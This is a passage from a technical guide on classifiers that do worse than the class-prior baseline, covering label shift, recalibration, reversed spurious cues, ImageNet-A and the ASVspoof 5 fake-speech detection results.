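Accuracy on small samples also varies widely, even without any bias. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide to psychiatric imaging, cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on two classes with uninformative labels. Chance can lower accuracy just as easily. Labeling 20 items by coin toss gives an accuracy of 30% or less in about 6% of trials.

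Two checks help with all these problems. The evaluator can run the class-prior baseline through the same cross-validation code, where an AUC other than 0.5 reveals the bias. A more thorough check is a permutation test, which repeats the whole procedure many times with shuffled labels and compares the real score with the resulting distribution. The shuffling should keep items from the same scene or patient together. A fixed test set, like the one in the running example, avoids the bias because a single model scores every item.

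### Test sets chosen because a model failed

A classifier can also score below the baseline because of how the test set was chosen. If someone kept only the 90 frames that the classifier in the running example got wrong, its accuracy would be 0. Always predicting "no pedestrian" would be right on 40 of them, and always predicting "pedestrian" on 50. No interval would reveal the problem, because the loss is real for those 90 frames but doesn't measure how the classifier performs on the road.

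The best-known image set of this kind is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They collected photographs of 200 kinds of object from public websites and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops of it correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each type of confusion could appear and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the networks' filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 entered the final set of 7,500 images.

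On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and DenseNet-121, a different design that was not used to select the images, scored 2.16%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal images of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. One variant of ResNet-50 got only 0.35% right, or about 26 images. Always answering "dragonfly" would get 80 right, so this variant did worse than a constant guess by a margin far too large to be due to chance.

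Networks that weren't used to select the images also scored low, which shows that image classifiers of the time shared weaknesses, as the dataset was meant to demonstrate. The low scores don't show how often such images occur. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, which suggests that the networks could correctly classify most of what people upload, although one correct crop out of ten was enough for a photograph to be removed.

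These scores are out of date. In the 2021 version of the paper, DeiT-base, an early vision transformer, already reached 28.2% on ImageNet-A, and image models have changed a great deal since then. The dataset's images were selected because one network design misclassified them, so a low score was never a fixed property of image classifiers.

Many test sets have a milder form of the same bias. Developers may build them from accident reports, user complaints or the frames on which an earlier version of the model was least certain. An evaluator can check whether any model's output influenced which items were included and, if so, repeat the comparison on a random sample from deployment. If the selection only made some items more likely to be included, weighting each item by the inverse of its selection probability can correct the score. Weighting can't make up for items that the selection rule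 always excluded, such as every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

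## Finding the cause and choosing the repair

If neither chance nor a faulty test explains why a classifier does worse than the baseline, an evaluator can look for the cause with four checks, starting with the easiest.

1. *Check the decision threshold.* If another threshold brings the normalised expected cost below 1, the scores are useful and developers only need to change how the system turns them into decisions.
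2. *Correct the outputs for the deployment prior.* If the log-loss then falls below the prior's, the main cause was probably label shift.
3. *Recalibrate on a labelled sample from deployment and score the result on other deployment data.* If this works and the prior correction didn't, the outputs are informative but have the wrong confidence or point to the wrong class.
4. *See what loss remains.* If the recalibrated outputs only match the prior, they contain no usable information about the class, and adjusting them further won't help.

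Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, put similar steps in a different order. They first estimate the new class frequencies, then recalibrate, adapt the metric and the decision rule, and finally validate the classifier on data from the new site. This order suits a hospital that is preparing to install a classifier. If the classifier is already in use and failing, it makes sense to start with the threshold, because changing it doesn't require new labels or a new model.

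An evaluator who has labelled deployment data can still benefit from trying the prior correction before recalibrating. With two classes, the correction requires only one new number, the share of positives, which is easier to estimate well from a small sample than a full recalibration map. The correction also helps identify the cause, since it works only if the class frequencies changed but the examples within each class still look the same.

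### Label shift and the prior correction

Suppose developers train a detector for a lung disease on equal numbers of X-rays with and without the disease. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves unflagged) are both 0.8. It outputs 0.8 for the X-rays it flags and 0.2 for the others. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated on balanced data. A clinic then uses the detector to screen a population in which 2% have the disease. Among 1,000 people, it finds 16 of the 20 cases and raises 196 false alarms. Its accuracy is 0.80, compared with 0.98 for the majority guess, and its log-loss is 0.500, compared with 0.098 for the deployment prior.

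If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is so high that the detector flags nobody, which only ties with the majority guess. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the clinic should flag anyone whose probability of disease exceeds 1/21, or 0.048. Both outputs exceed this, so the clinic would flag everyone and raise 980 false alarms. Flagging nobody would be as bad as 400 false alarms, and flagging only the 212 people with an output of 0.8 would be as bad as 276. The scores are therefore useful when misses are weighted this way, but the probabilities are wrong for this population.

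The prior correction fixes the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) × π_new(y)/π_old(y),

where π_old is the training prior and π_new the deployment prior. With two classes, this multiplies the odds of every output by the new prior odds divided by the old ones. Here the factor is (2/98)/(50/50), or about 0.0204. An output of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 0.082, a probability of 7.5%. An output of 0.2 becomes 0.5%. The log-loss falls to 0.082, or 0.83 times the prior's.

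At equal costs, the corrected detector always predicts "negative" because 7.5% is below one half, so it ties with the majority guess. Its probabilities are still more useful than the prior. With a cost ratio of 20, the clinic's rule now flags exactly the 212 people it should, and flagging them beats flagging everyone or no one at any ratio from about 12 to 196.

Godau and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image tasks. They trained neural networks, tested them during development on balanced data, and then made the largest class in the deployment data up to ten times as common as the smallest. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer to the deployment data. When they recalibrated the outputs for the new class frequencies and chose the most probable class, the expected cost, with all errors weighted equally, was on average 25% lower than without recalibration.

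Their method weights each class by π_new/π_old while fitting the recalibration map, which must include a constant shift for each class. *Temperature scaling*, a popular method, has no such shift. It divides a network's scores by a single number before they are converted to probabilities, so with two classes an output of 0.5 stays at 0.5. It could not improve the X-ray detector's log-loss, because the detector's outputs would still be symmetrical around 0.5 and right 80% of the time. The best confidence for that accuracy is 0.8, which the detector already uses.

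Developers seem to neglect these steps. Godau and colleagues found that, of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration and about three quarters reported no decision rule. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, still says that common ways of developing models don't sufficiently address changes in prevalence.

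The prior correction can make the probabilities worse if the outputs were not already calibrated. In the running example, the developers trained on balanced data and 10% of the road frames show a pedestrian, so the correction divides the odds by 9. The output of 0.99 becomes 0.917, and 0.01 becomes 0.001. The probabilities for the flagged frames improve, but those for the 50 missed pedestrians become about nine times smaller, and the log-loss rises from 0.424 to 0.444. If the developers first recalibrate on balanced validation data, they get the outputs of 0.918 and 0.344 found earlier, and dividing the odds by 9 then gives 0.556 and 0.055. This matches ideal recalibration without needing any labels from the road, provided each class looks the same on the road as in the balanced data.

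### Estimating the new prior without labels

The correction requires the deployment prior, which may come from medical records or traffic counts. Otherwise, an evaluator can estimate the prior from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled deployment data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) compares the main methods.

The simplest method uses the detector's known error rates. If it flags a share f of the new cases, and the sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, then

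f = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

The X-ray detector flags 21.2% of the people screened, so π = (0.212 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.02. With more classes, the same calculation requires inverting the confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier chooses each class for each true class. Lipton and colleagues use a version that estimates the ratio π_new/π_old directly.

This estimate is imprecise for a rare disease. With 1,000 unlabelled X-rays, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, larger than the 2% share being estimated, and about one sample in six would give a negative share. Sipka and colleagues found that negative estimates are common in practice. They instead choose the non-negative class shares that make the observed decisions most likely. The estimated share of a rare class may then be exactly zero, and correcting with a zero prior would rule the disease out for everyone.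 Their second method avoids this by mildly favouring class distributions without zeros.

About 18,600 unlabelled X-rays would reduce the sampling error to half a percentage point, but more unlabelled data can't correct a wrong error rate. If the detector's false-alarm rate at the clinic were 21% instead of the assumed 20%, the estimated share would be 3.6% instead of 2%.

The other main method is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Saerens and colleagues proposed for this purpose. It starts from the training prior, corrects every output for the current estimate of the new prior, averages the corrected outputs to get the next estimate, and repeats. For the X-ray detector, the first four estimates are 50%, 33%, 23% and 17%, and they eventually settle at 2%.

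EM uses the classifier's probabilities, so it depends on their calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that EM needs a completely calibrated classifier to converge to the true prior, and that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate, a requirement later papers rarely mention. On the overconfident outputs of the running example, EM would converge to 8.2% instead of 10%. Calibrating with a shift for each class before running EM has worked well, and Sipka and colleagues report that this combination outperformed two methods that retrain the classifier with reweighted data. In their own experiments, methods based on the confusion matrix did even better in most cases. The best practice they found raised accuracy by 1.1% on images collected from the web and 3.4% on plant species.

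These results may not carry over to large deployed systems. According to *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), researchers have tested such estimators mainly on fairly small datasets and have rarely considered imbalanced training data. All the methods also assume that each class looks the same as before. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a way to check this by distinguishing changes in prevalence from changes in the images' appearance and from mixtures of both. The method was accurate in tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

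### Adjusting the average output

In *Shift Happens*, Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) propose an adjustment that doesn't assume label shift. If the class shares in the new data are known, the average output for each class should equal that class's share. Many sets of outputs meet this condition, so they choose the one closest to the original outputs, measuring distance by the divergence of the score that the developers want to improve. They prove that if the shares are exactly right, this never increases the score's loss, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

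For log-loss with two classes, the adjustment multiplies all odds by a constant, as the prior correction does. The prior correction calculates the constant from the training and deployment priors, while Heiser and colleagues choose the constant that gives the right average. For the X-ray detector, the two constants are the same. For the overconfident classifier in the running example, the prior correction multiplies the odds by 0.11. Heiser's adjustment multiplies them by 1.18, because the outputs already average 9.8% and should average 10%. This adjustment lowers the log-loss from 0.4236 to 0.4235, so it is safe here but almost useless, and the guarantee doesn't mean the classifier will beat the prior.

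The adjustment method also has to match the score. For the Brier score, the adjustment instead adds a constant to the outputs while keeping them between 0 and 1. Using the log-loss adjustment can increase the Brier score, and using the Brier adjustment can increase log-loss.

Heiser and colleagues tested their adjustment on 590 sets of predictions from 56 public classification tasks, with four kinds of artificial shift. When they gave it class shares that were wrong by 1 to 8 percentage points, it sometimes increased the loss. On average, though, it still reduced the Brier score more than the prior correction did at every level of shift and error, and it did better on log-loss in 13 of 15 combinations. The adjustment seems the better choice if developers know the class shares but doubt that the classes still look the same.

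### What each recalibration assumes

Knowing the share of each class doesn't determine the correct probability for each case. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) describes this problem in banking, where a lender may have a good estimate of next year's default rate but won't know for some time which borrowers will default. Many ways of adjusting the old probabilities give the right average, and each implies a different assumption about what changed.

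| Method | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Capped scaling | Multiplies every probability by the same factor, up to a maximum of 1 | Each input's risk rose or fell by the same factor |
| Prior correction | Multiplies all odds by the ratio of new to old prior odds | Each class looks the same as before |
| Factorizable joint shift | Multiplies all odds by a constant that gives the right average | The change splits into one factor for the input and one for the class |
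| Quasi moment matching | Fits a map that gives the right average and preserves the AUC | The classifier ranks cases as well as before |

Tasche compares the methods on an artificial rating scale with 17 grades. The default rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the distribution of borrowers over the grades changes in a way that label shift can't explain. The prior correction gives an average default probability of 6.0% instead of 5%. If its corrected probabilities were true, the AUC would be 0.930, compared with 0.802 before the shift. With capped scaling, it would be 0.950. A bank using either method would in effect be assuming that its model had become much better at separating good borrowers from bad ones. Tasche thinks it is more sensible to assume that the AUC hasn't changed. In his example, this also gives more cautious results on a simple stand-in for the formulas that set a bank's minimum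 capital.

If an evaluator corrects the outputs for a prior from an independent source, the average of the corrected outputs should equal that prior. In the running example, correcting the overconfident outputs for a 10% prior gives an average of 8.4%, so the developers could have noticed the problem before they used the correction. This check is useless for a prior estimated by EM, because EM sets the prior to the value that makes the two equal.

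All the methods that Tasche compares assume that the old output contains everything the input can reveal about the class in the new population. They also keep the outputs in the same order, apart from ties, which assumes that the old ranking still holds after the shift. Both assumptions may fail if the classifier relied on a cue whose relationship to the class has changed.

### A cue that reverses

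Suppose a classifier distinguishes photographs of cows from photographs of camels by the colour of the ground. Half the training photographs show cows and half show camels, with 90% of the cows on green ground and 90% of the camels on sand. The classifier gives "cow" a probability of 90% on green ground and 10% on sand, which is perfectly calibrated for the training data. It is then tested on photographs mostly of cows on beaches and camels in grassy zoos, where the ground colour matches the animal only 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the majority guess, and its log-loss is 2.08, compared with 0.69 for the prior.

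The ground colour is as informative as before, but it now indicates the opposite class. The resolution is unchanged at 0.368 nats, while the calibration loss has risen from 0 to 1.758. Recalibrating by swapping the predicted probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the log-loss to 0.325, the same as in training.

No check on the outputs alone can reveal this. Half of them are still 0.9 and half are still 0.1, so every method above would estimate an unchanged prior of 50% and leave the outputs as they are. A test on the images might show that something has changed, but only labels can show that green ground now usually means a camel. In a case this extreme, very few labels are enough. If the cue still agreed with the class 90% of the time, the chance of five or fewer correct answers on ten random photographs would be less than 0.2%.

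The recalibration map must also be able to reverse the order of the outputs. Isotonic regression can't, because its map never falls as the output rises, and temperature scaling can't with a positive temperature. At best, either method would move every output to 0.5, which only matches the prior. An evaluator using one of them might wrongly conclude that the outputs contain no information. A table of the class shares for each range of outputs prevents this mistake.

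The best-known experiment of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They split a standard set of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They then switched the class of a random 25% of the images, so that the shape of the digit predicted the class only 75% of the time, and coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the class in 80% of the images in one training group, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set.

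A network with standard training classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images, where random guessing would score 50%. A network trained only on grey images scored 73.0% on the test set. The network trained on coloured images had therefore failed to use a fairly good cue, because colour was a better one during training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In this version, standard training gives a predictor that is wrong 90% of the time after the reversal, like the cow classifier.

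The 2019 paper proposes invariant risk minimization, which uses the difference between the training groups. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever making all outputs more or less confident would improve the loss in one of the groups. A network that relies on colour should be 80% confident in one group and 90% in the other, so it can't avoid the penalty in both. Digit shape is equally reliable in both groups, so a network that relies on it can. With the penalty, accuracy was 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test set.

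*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reversals in text. A marker word was inserted that agreed with the class in 70% of the texts in one training group and 90% in the other, but never in the test set. On two balanced two-class tasks, a standard classifier scored 11.7% when judging whether book reviews were helpful and 14.7% when distinguishing thrillers from romances. The invariance penalty raised these scores to 67.2% and 72.8%.

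They also used a naturally occurring cue, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. The person's gender matched the one typical of their profession in 99% of one training group, 80% of the other, and none of the test data. Standard classifiers scored below the 50% expected from a coin toss on seven of ten pairs of professions. The worst result was 8.4%, for attorneys and paralegals, and the penalty raised it to only 47.1%.

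Reversals as complete as these are artificial, and researchers disagree about how often milder ones occur in practice. On many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate after a shift, which suggests that reversed cues are rare. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that most of these benchmarks don't contain the changes in misleading cues that would do harm (*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, 2025). Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to find subsets of benchmark test sets in which the models that were better on familiar data did worse, and some of these subsets covered more than half of a test set (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Because the algorithm searched for this pattern, the subsets show that pooled results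 can hide it, but not how often it would occur in a deployed system. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to produce the same pattern (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2025).

A negative relation between models is also weaker evidence than a score below the baseline, since every model compared may still beat the majority guess. In clinical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports results worse than chance when the misleading cue was extremely strong in training and then flipped. Training methods designed to ignore such cues improved results significantly only in these extreme cases, and their results were still quite poor.

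### Overconfidence or lost information

Two classifiers can do equally badly for different reasons. The detector in the running example has a log-loss of 0.424 and is overconfident, but its flags are informative. Suppose fog covers the camera lens of a second detector, which flags 90 of the 1,000 frames at random and assigns a probability of 0.73 to those frames and 0.05 to the rest. Pedestrians appear in 10% of both the flagged and unflagged frames, so its resolution is 0, compared with 0.070 in the running example. Its log-loss is also 0.424, although its calibration loss is lower, at 0.098 compared with 0.168.

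Ideal recalibration changes both of the fogged detector's outputs to 0.10, because that is the true share in both groups. The detector then matches the prior's prediction for every frame, and no other map of its outputs can do better.

The table shows the log-loss in all four examples. The prior correction assumes a balanced training set. The last column shows the log-loss after ideal recalibration on deployment labels, using a map that can reverse the outputs.

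| Example | Deployment prior | Classifier | After prior correction | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift (X-ray detector) | 0.098 | 0.500 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Reversed cue (cows and camels) | 0.693 | 2.083 | 2.083 | 0.325 |
| Overconfidence (running example) | 0.325 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.256 |
| Lost information (fogged lens) | 0.325 | 0.424 | 0.508 | 0.325 |

The estimated resolution is almost never exactly zero in a real sample, because the class shares in the groups differ slightly by chance. With two output values and n independent labelled items, an estimate above about 1.92/n nats is significant at the 5% level. For 1,000 frames, this threshold is 0.0019, far below the running example's resolution of 0.070. The X-ray detector's resolution is only 0.016, so a test on 100 X-rays, where the threshold is 0.019, would often miss it. A sample of that size would also contain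 only about two people with the disease, too few to judge a detector.

### Recalibrate, retrain, abstain or withdraw

Developers should recalibrate if the resolution is clearly above zero and they expect the new conditions to last. For pure label shift, the prior correction may be enough, and they can repeat it whenever the class frequencies change. Retraining for every new prior would be slow, and Heiser and colleagues note that it is sometimes impossible because the original training data are no longer available.

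When a cue has reversed, recalibration gives the best score at first. Swapping all the answers of the standard Colored MNIST network would raise its test accuracy to 82.9%, compared with 66.9% from invariant training. But the swapped network would be right on only 12.6% of images like those it was trained on. A cue that has reversed once may reverse again, so swapping the answers is at most a temporary repair.

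Retraining is the better repair if the images contain information that the classifier doesn't use. To check, the evaluator can ask people to label a sample from the images alone and compare their labels with the truth from another source. If people can recognise pedestrians through the fog, a new model trained on foggy frames can probably learn to do so too. If they can't, the car will probably need another sensor.

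Training a model to ignore an unstable cue can reduce its accuracy on familiar data. In the main experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, the invariance penalty lowered that accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. In another experiment, they inserted actors' names into film reviews as a misleading cue. A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name suggested the wrong answer, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unaltered reviews. The method also requires groups of training data that differ in how reliable the cue is, which developers who collected all their data in one place may not have.

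Abstaining means passing a case to a person or another system. It makes sense if the classifier is useful for some cases and uncertain about others. Let a referral cost h, on the same scale as the errors. The system should refer a case with probability q of being positive if h is lower than the expected costs of both flagging (1 − q) and not flagging (r·q). Suppose the screening clinic has a cost ratio of 20, and a radiologist who is always right can check an X-ray at a cost of 0.3. With the corrected outputs, the clinic refers the 212 people in every 1,000 whose probability is 7.5% and clears the rest. This costs 212 × 0.3 for the referrals plus 4 × 20 for the misses, or about 144, compared with 276 without referrals.

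With the uncorrected outputs, the same rule would flag the 212 people at once and refer the other 788 for expert readings, at a total cost of 432. Flagging nobody would cost less, at 400. Developers therefore need to correct the probabilities before they let a system decide when to abstain.

Withdrawing the classifier is appropriate if its recalibrated outputs show no measurable resolution on an adequate sample, or if the developers can't get the labels needed to check a repair. They can also withdraw it for only one slice of the data. For example, a car might keep using its pedestrian classifier by day and ignore it in fog, where its planner would have to use the pedestrian rate for foggy roads instead. If missing a pedestrian is enough worse than a false alarm, the best single decision for all foggy roads may be not to drive.

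## Measured cases in images, speech and driving

Researchers seldom report the class-prior baseline, but many publish enough figures for a reader to calculate it. Fake-voice detectors often do worse than this baseline when users read their scores as probabilities, but rarely when users use the scores only to make decisions. In one driving test, most models answered yes/no questions less accurately than a program that always outputs "no".

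### Speech: fakes made by unfamiliar methods

ASVspoof 5 was a competition for programs that distinguish genuine recordings of speech from synthetic or cloned ones. The organisers made the test data differ from the training data (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). They used eight ways of faking speech in the training set, eight others in the development set and a further 16 in the final test. Seven of those 16 include a filter designed to mislead automatic systems. The organisers also compressed many of the test recordings, using the kinds of compression found in phone networks and music files. Genuine speech made up 10% of the 182,357 training recordings and 20% of the 680,774 test recordings, so the class frequencies changed too.

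The people who built the test attacks could try their fake voices on stand-in detectors and adjust the voices until they fooled them. The stand-ins included AASIST and RawNet2, two established network designs that the organisers also used for their baseline systems. The baselines therefore scored low partly because of how the organisers built the test, as with the photographs in ImageNet-A. This approach is more realistic for fraud than for photographs, since a real attacker would also test a fake voice before using it.

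The main score is a normalised cost,

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted).

The factor 1.9 comes from two assumptions: that 5% of recordings are fake, and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. A program that accepts everything has a cost of 1, and one that rejects everything has a cost of 1.9. The best constant decision therefore has a cost of 1, as with the normalised expected cost used earlier. The organisers calculate two versions of this cost. The *minimum cost* uses whichever threshold works best on the test labels, so it cannot exceed 1. The *actual cost* uses a threshold fixed in advance, which is right only if the scores are log-likelihood ratios.

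A log-likelihood ratio s is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the recording is genuine than if it is fake. A value of 0 means that the evidence favours neither. The *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr, evaluates such scores directly:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e^−s) over genuine recordings + average of log₂(1 + e^s) over fakes].

Cllr is the normalised log-loss for a population in which half the recordings are genuine. A detector that always outputs a log-likelihood ratio of 0 has a Cllr of 1. The pedestrian detector in the running example was trained on balanced data, so the log-odds of its outputs serve as log-likelihood ratios. Its Cllr is 1.261/0.693 = 1.82. Cllr gives the two classes equal weight, so a change in their frequencies alone can't raise it.

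The competition had a closed condition, in which teams could train only on the data provided, and an open condition, which also allowed outside data and pretrained speech models. The table gives five of the results.

| System | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST baseline (closed) | 0.711 | 0.930 | 4.001 |
| RawNet2 baseline (closed) | 0.827 | 0.992 | 4.094 |
| Team T32, first place (closed) | 0.244 | 0.996 | 0.946 |
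| Team T24, third place (closed) | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.418 |
| Team T45, first place (open) | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.792 |

AASIST's decisions were slightly better than accepting every recording, but its log-loss (Cllr) was four times that of a detector with no evidence. Both can be true because an extreme error counts the same as a narrow one when only decisions are scored. Suppose a detector gives a fake a score of 10, which means odds of about 22,000 to 1 that it is genuine. Accepting this fake adds as much to the actual cost as accepting one with a score of 0, but it adds 14.4 bits instead of 1 to the sum used to calculate Cllr.

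Of the 33 entries in the closed condition, including the two baselines, 22 have a Cllr above 1, but only two have an actual cost above 1. Of the 34 entries in the open condition, six have a Cllr above 1 and one has an actual cost above 1. These figures overstate how many detectors were overconfident. Eleven closed entries and 14 open ones, including the winner of the open condition, have an actual cost of exactly 1.0000. Wang and colleagues explain that systems with this result had scaled their scores to between 0 and 1. Because the fixed threshold was −0.64, these systems accepted every recording.

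The same scaling also limits Cllr. With scores between 0 and 1, Cllr can't fall below 0.73 even if a detector separates the classes perfectly, or exceed 1.45 even if it is wrong every time. Eleven closed entries lie between these limits. Nine of them are above 1, possibly only because of the scale. Ten other closed entries, including both baselines, have a Cllr above 1.45, up to 6.63. This scale can't produce values that high, so these ten are the clearest cases of misplaced confidence.

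The organisers encouraged teams to submit calibrated scores but didn't require it. They ranked entries by minimum cost, which doesn't change under any recalibration that keeps the scores in order, so calibrating didn't improve a team's rank. The counts therefore reflect what developers submit when the ranking doesn't reward calibration. The technology allowed good calibration, since team T24's actual cost was almost equal to its minimum cost on the same recordings.

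A second track of the competition tested whole speaker-verification systems, which must reject other people's voices as well as fakes. One baseline combined a verification system with AASIST. Its cost at the best threshold was 0.681, compared with 1 for accepting everyone. When the organisers replaced AASIST with a detector that guesses at random, the cost rose only to 0.687. Comparing the two results shows that nearly all of the improvement over accepting everyone came from recognising the speaker, and very little from AASIST catching fakes.

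### What recalibration achieved on speech

Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026), in *WeDefense*, a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, tested recalibration on the ASVspoof 5 data. The networks included ResNet18, an ordinary image-style network trained from scratch, and SSL-MHFA, which builds on a large pretrained speech model. They first converted each network's output to a log-likelihood ratio and removed the effect of the training prior. They then rescaled and shifted every score *s* to *a*·*s* + *b*, fitting *a* and *b* by logistic regression on the development set.

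| Detector | Cllr, development | Cllr, test | Actual cost, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.143 | 5.919 | 0.887 |
| ResNet18, recalibrated | 0.538 | 0.914 | 0.723 |
| SSL-MHFA | 0.403 | 1.279 | 0.417 |
| SSL-MHFA, recalibrated | 0.076 | 0.564 | 0.224 |

Before recalibration, SSL-MHFA was worse than the prior as a source of probabilities, but the weighted error of its decisions was less than half that of accepting everything. A bank that only blocks or allows calls could therefore have used it without recalibration, but a court could not have relied on it to measure how strongly a recording supports one side.

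In principle, the first conversion should have calibrated the scores. Zhang and colleagues say that in practice, overfitting or a mismatch between the training and test data often destroys calibration. ResNet18's Cllr was already poor on the development set, at 4.1, and rose to 5.9 on the test set. This suggests that both problems contributed, or at least that new attacks were not the only cause.

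The development set contained different attacks from the test set, but the calibration maps fitted on it still brought both detectors' Cllr below 1 on the test set. The maps did not transfer fully, as SSL-MHFA's Cllr after recalibration was more than seven times as high on the test set as on the development set, and ResNet18's was only 9% better than that of a detector with no evidence.

A third network, LCNN-LSTM, had an equal error rate of 21.8% on the development set and 50.4% on the test set, where chance is 50%. Recalibration could not have fixed this, because the equal error rate is already measured at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to attacks aimed at that design.

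The choice of calibration data can matter more than the amount. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, trained five small networks, each to recognise one flaw of synthetic speech, such as a jumpy pitch or an overly smooth spectrum. They calibrated each network's output into a log-likelihood ratio and added up the five results. They compared four sources of fakes for the calibration:

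- real speech that they had altered to imitate the flaw, as in training
- one attack from the 2015 ASVspoof data for each network, chosen to match its flaw
- one attack from the 2019 data for each network, chosen in the same way
- all the chosen 2019 attacks pooled into one set, which every network shared

On the 2019 test data, only the pooled set gave a Cllr below 1. Its best Cllr was 0.638, with an equal error rate of 19.8%, using 50 fakes per type of attack. Negroni and colleagues varied the number of fakes per attack from 10 to 1,000. This made little difference with the pooled set and never brought the other three sets below 1.

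A likely reason is that a network calibrated only on fakes with the flaw it detects learns to treat the absence of that flaw as strong evidence of genuine speech. Several networks then score a fake with a different flaw strongly as genuine, and summing the scores compounds the error. Pooling the attacks adds such fakes to the calibration data. It can't add attacks that nobody has collected yet, and the 0.638 comes from a test on the same series of recordings as the calibration attacks.

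How the networks were combined also affected the result. Taking the highest of the five ratios gave an equal error rate of 22.2% and a Cllr of 0.855. A learned weighting gave a slightly better error rate, 21.5%, but a worse Cllr, 0.907.

### Images: drifting towards the training prior

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs of many networks tend towards a constant. This constant is often close to the best prediction possible without the input, which for a classifier trained on log-loss is the class prior of the training data. A network that fell back on this prior when given unfamiliar images would avoid the confident errors seen in speech.

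Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets. Six have class labels: small photographs with added noise and other corruptions, ImageNet objects drawn as sketches or in other artistic styles, furniture in clip art instead of product photographs, two sets with new subtypes of familiar classes, and Amazon reviews by new users. The other two, faces and skin lesions, have numerical labels. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant that the two were indistinguishable, and 1 meant that they were fully separable. They then measured the average divergence between the network's outputs and the best constant prediction. This divergence tended to be smaller for more unfamiliar test sets.

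Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. In a trained network, the features of familiar inputs lie mostly in the few directions the weights respond to. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the weights shrink them further at each layer. By the last layers, the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, so that only the later biases remained, the output was close to the training prior. They also proved a version of the shrinking effect for a simplified type of deep network.

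The drift towards the prior has exceptions. When handwritten digits were altered to fool a classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved further from the prior. The predictions of a network that estimates age from a face drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for the noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore still contain a strong form of a cue the network uses.

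The way the reviews were selected also weakens the evidence from them. Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified reviews to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident on their errors even in familiar data, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the prior.

### Why a drifting network can still do worse than the prior

Even a complete return to the training prior protects a classifier only if the class frequencies stay the same. If fog pushed the network in the running example all the way back to its balanced training prior, its normalised log-loss would be 2.13, compared with 1.30 when it was overconfident. Its decisions would suffer less, because with a cost ratio of 20, a car acting on an output of 0.50 would brake at every frame, which is the best constant decision.

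A network whose outputs move only part of the way back to the class prior can remain overconfident, even if the class frequencies don't change. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so the prior's log-loss is 2.303 nats. The network gives its top class a probability of 0.99 on clear images and 0.70 on corrupted ones, and divides the rest evenly among the other nine classes. At 0.70, it must be right on more than 36% of the corrupted images to beat the prior. If it is right on 30%, its log-loss is 2.488, which is still worse than the prior's but much lower than the 4.765 it would have had at its original confidence.

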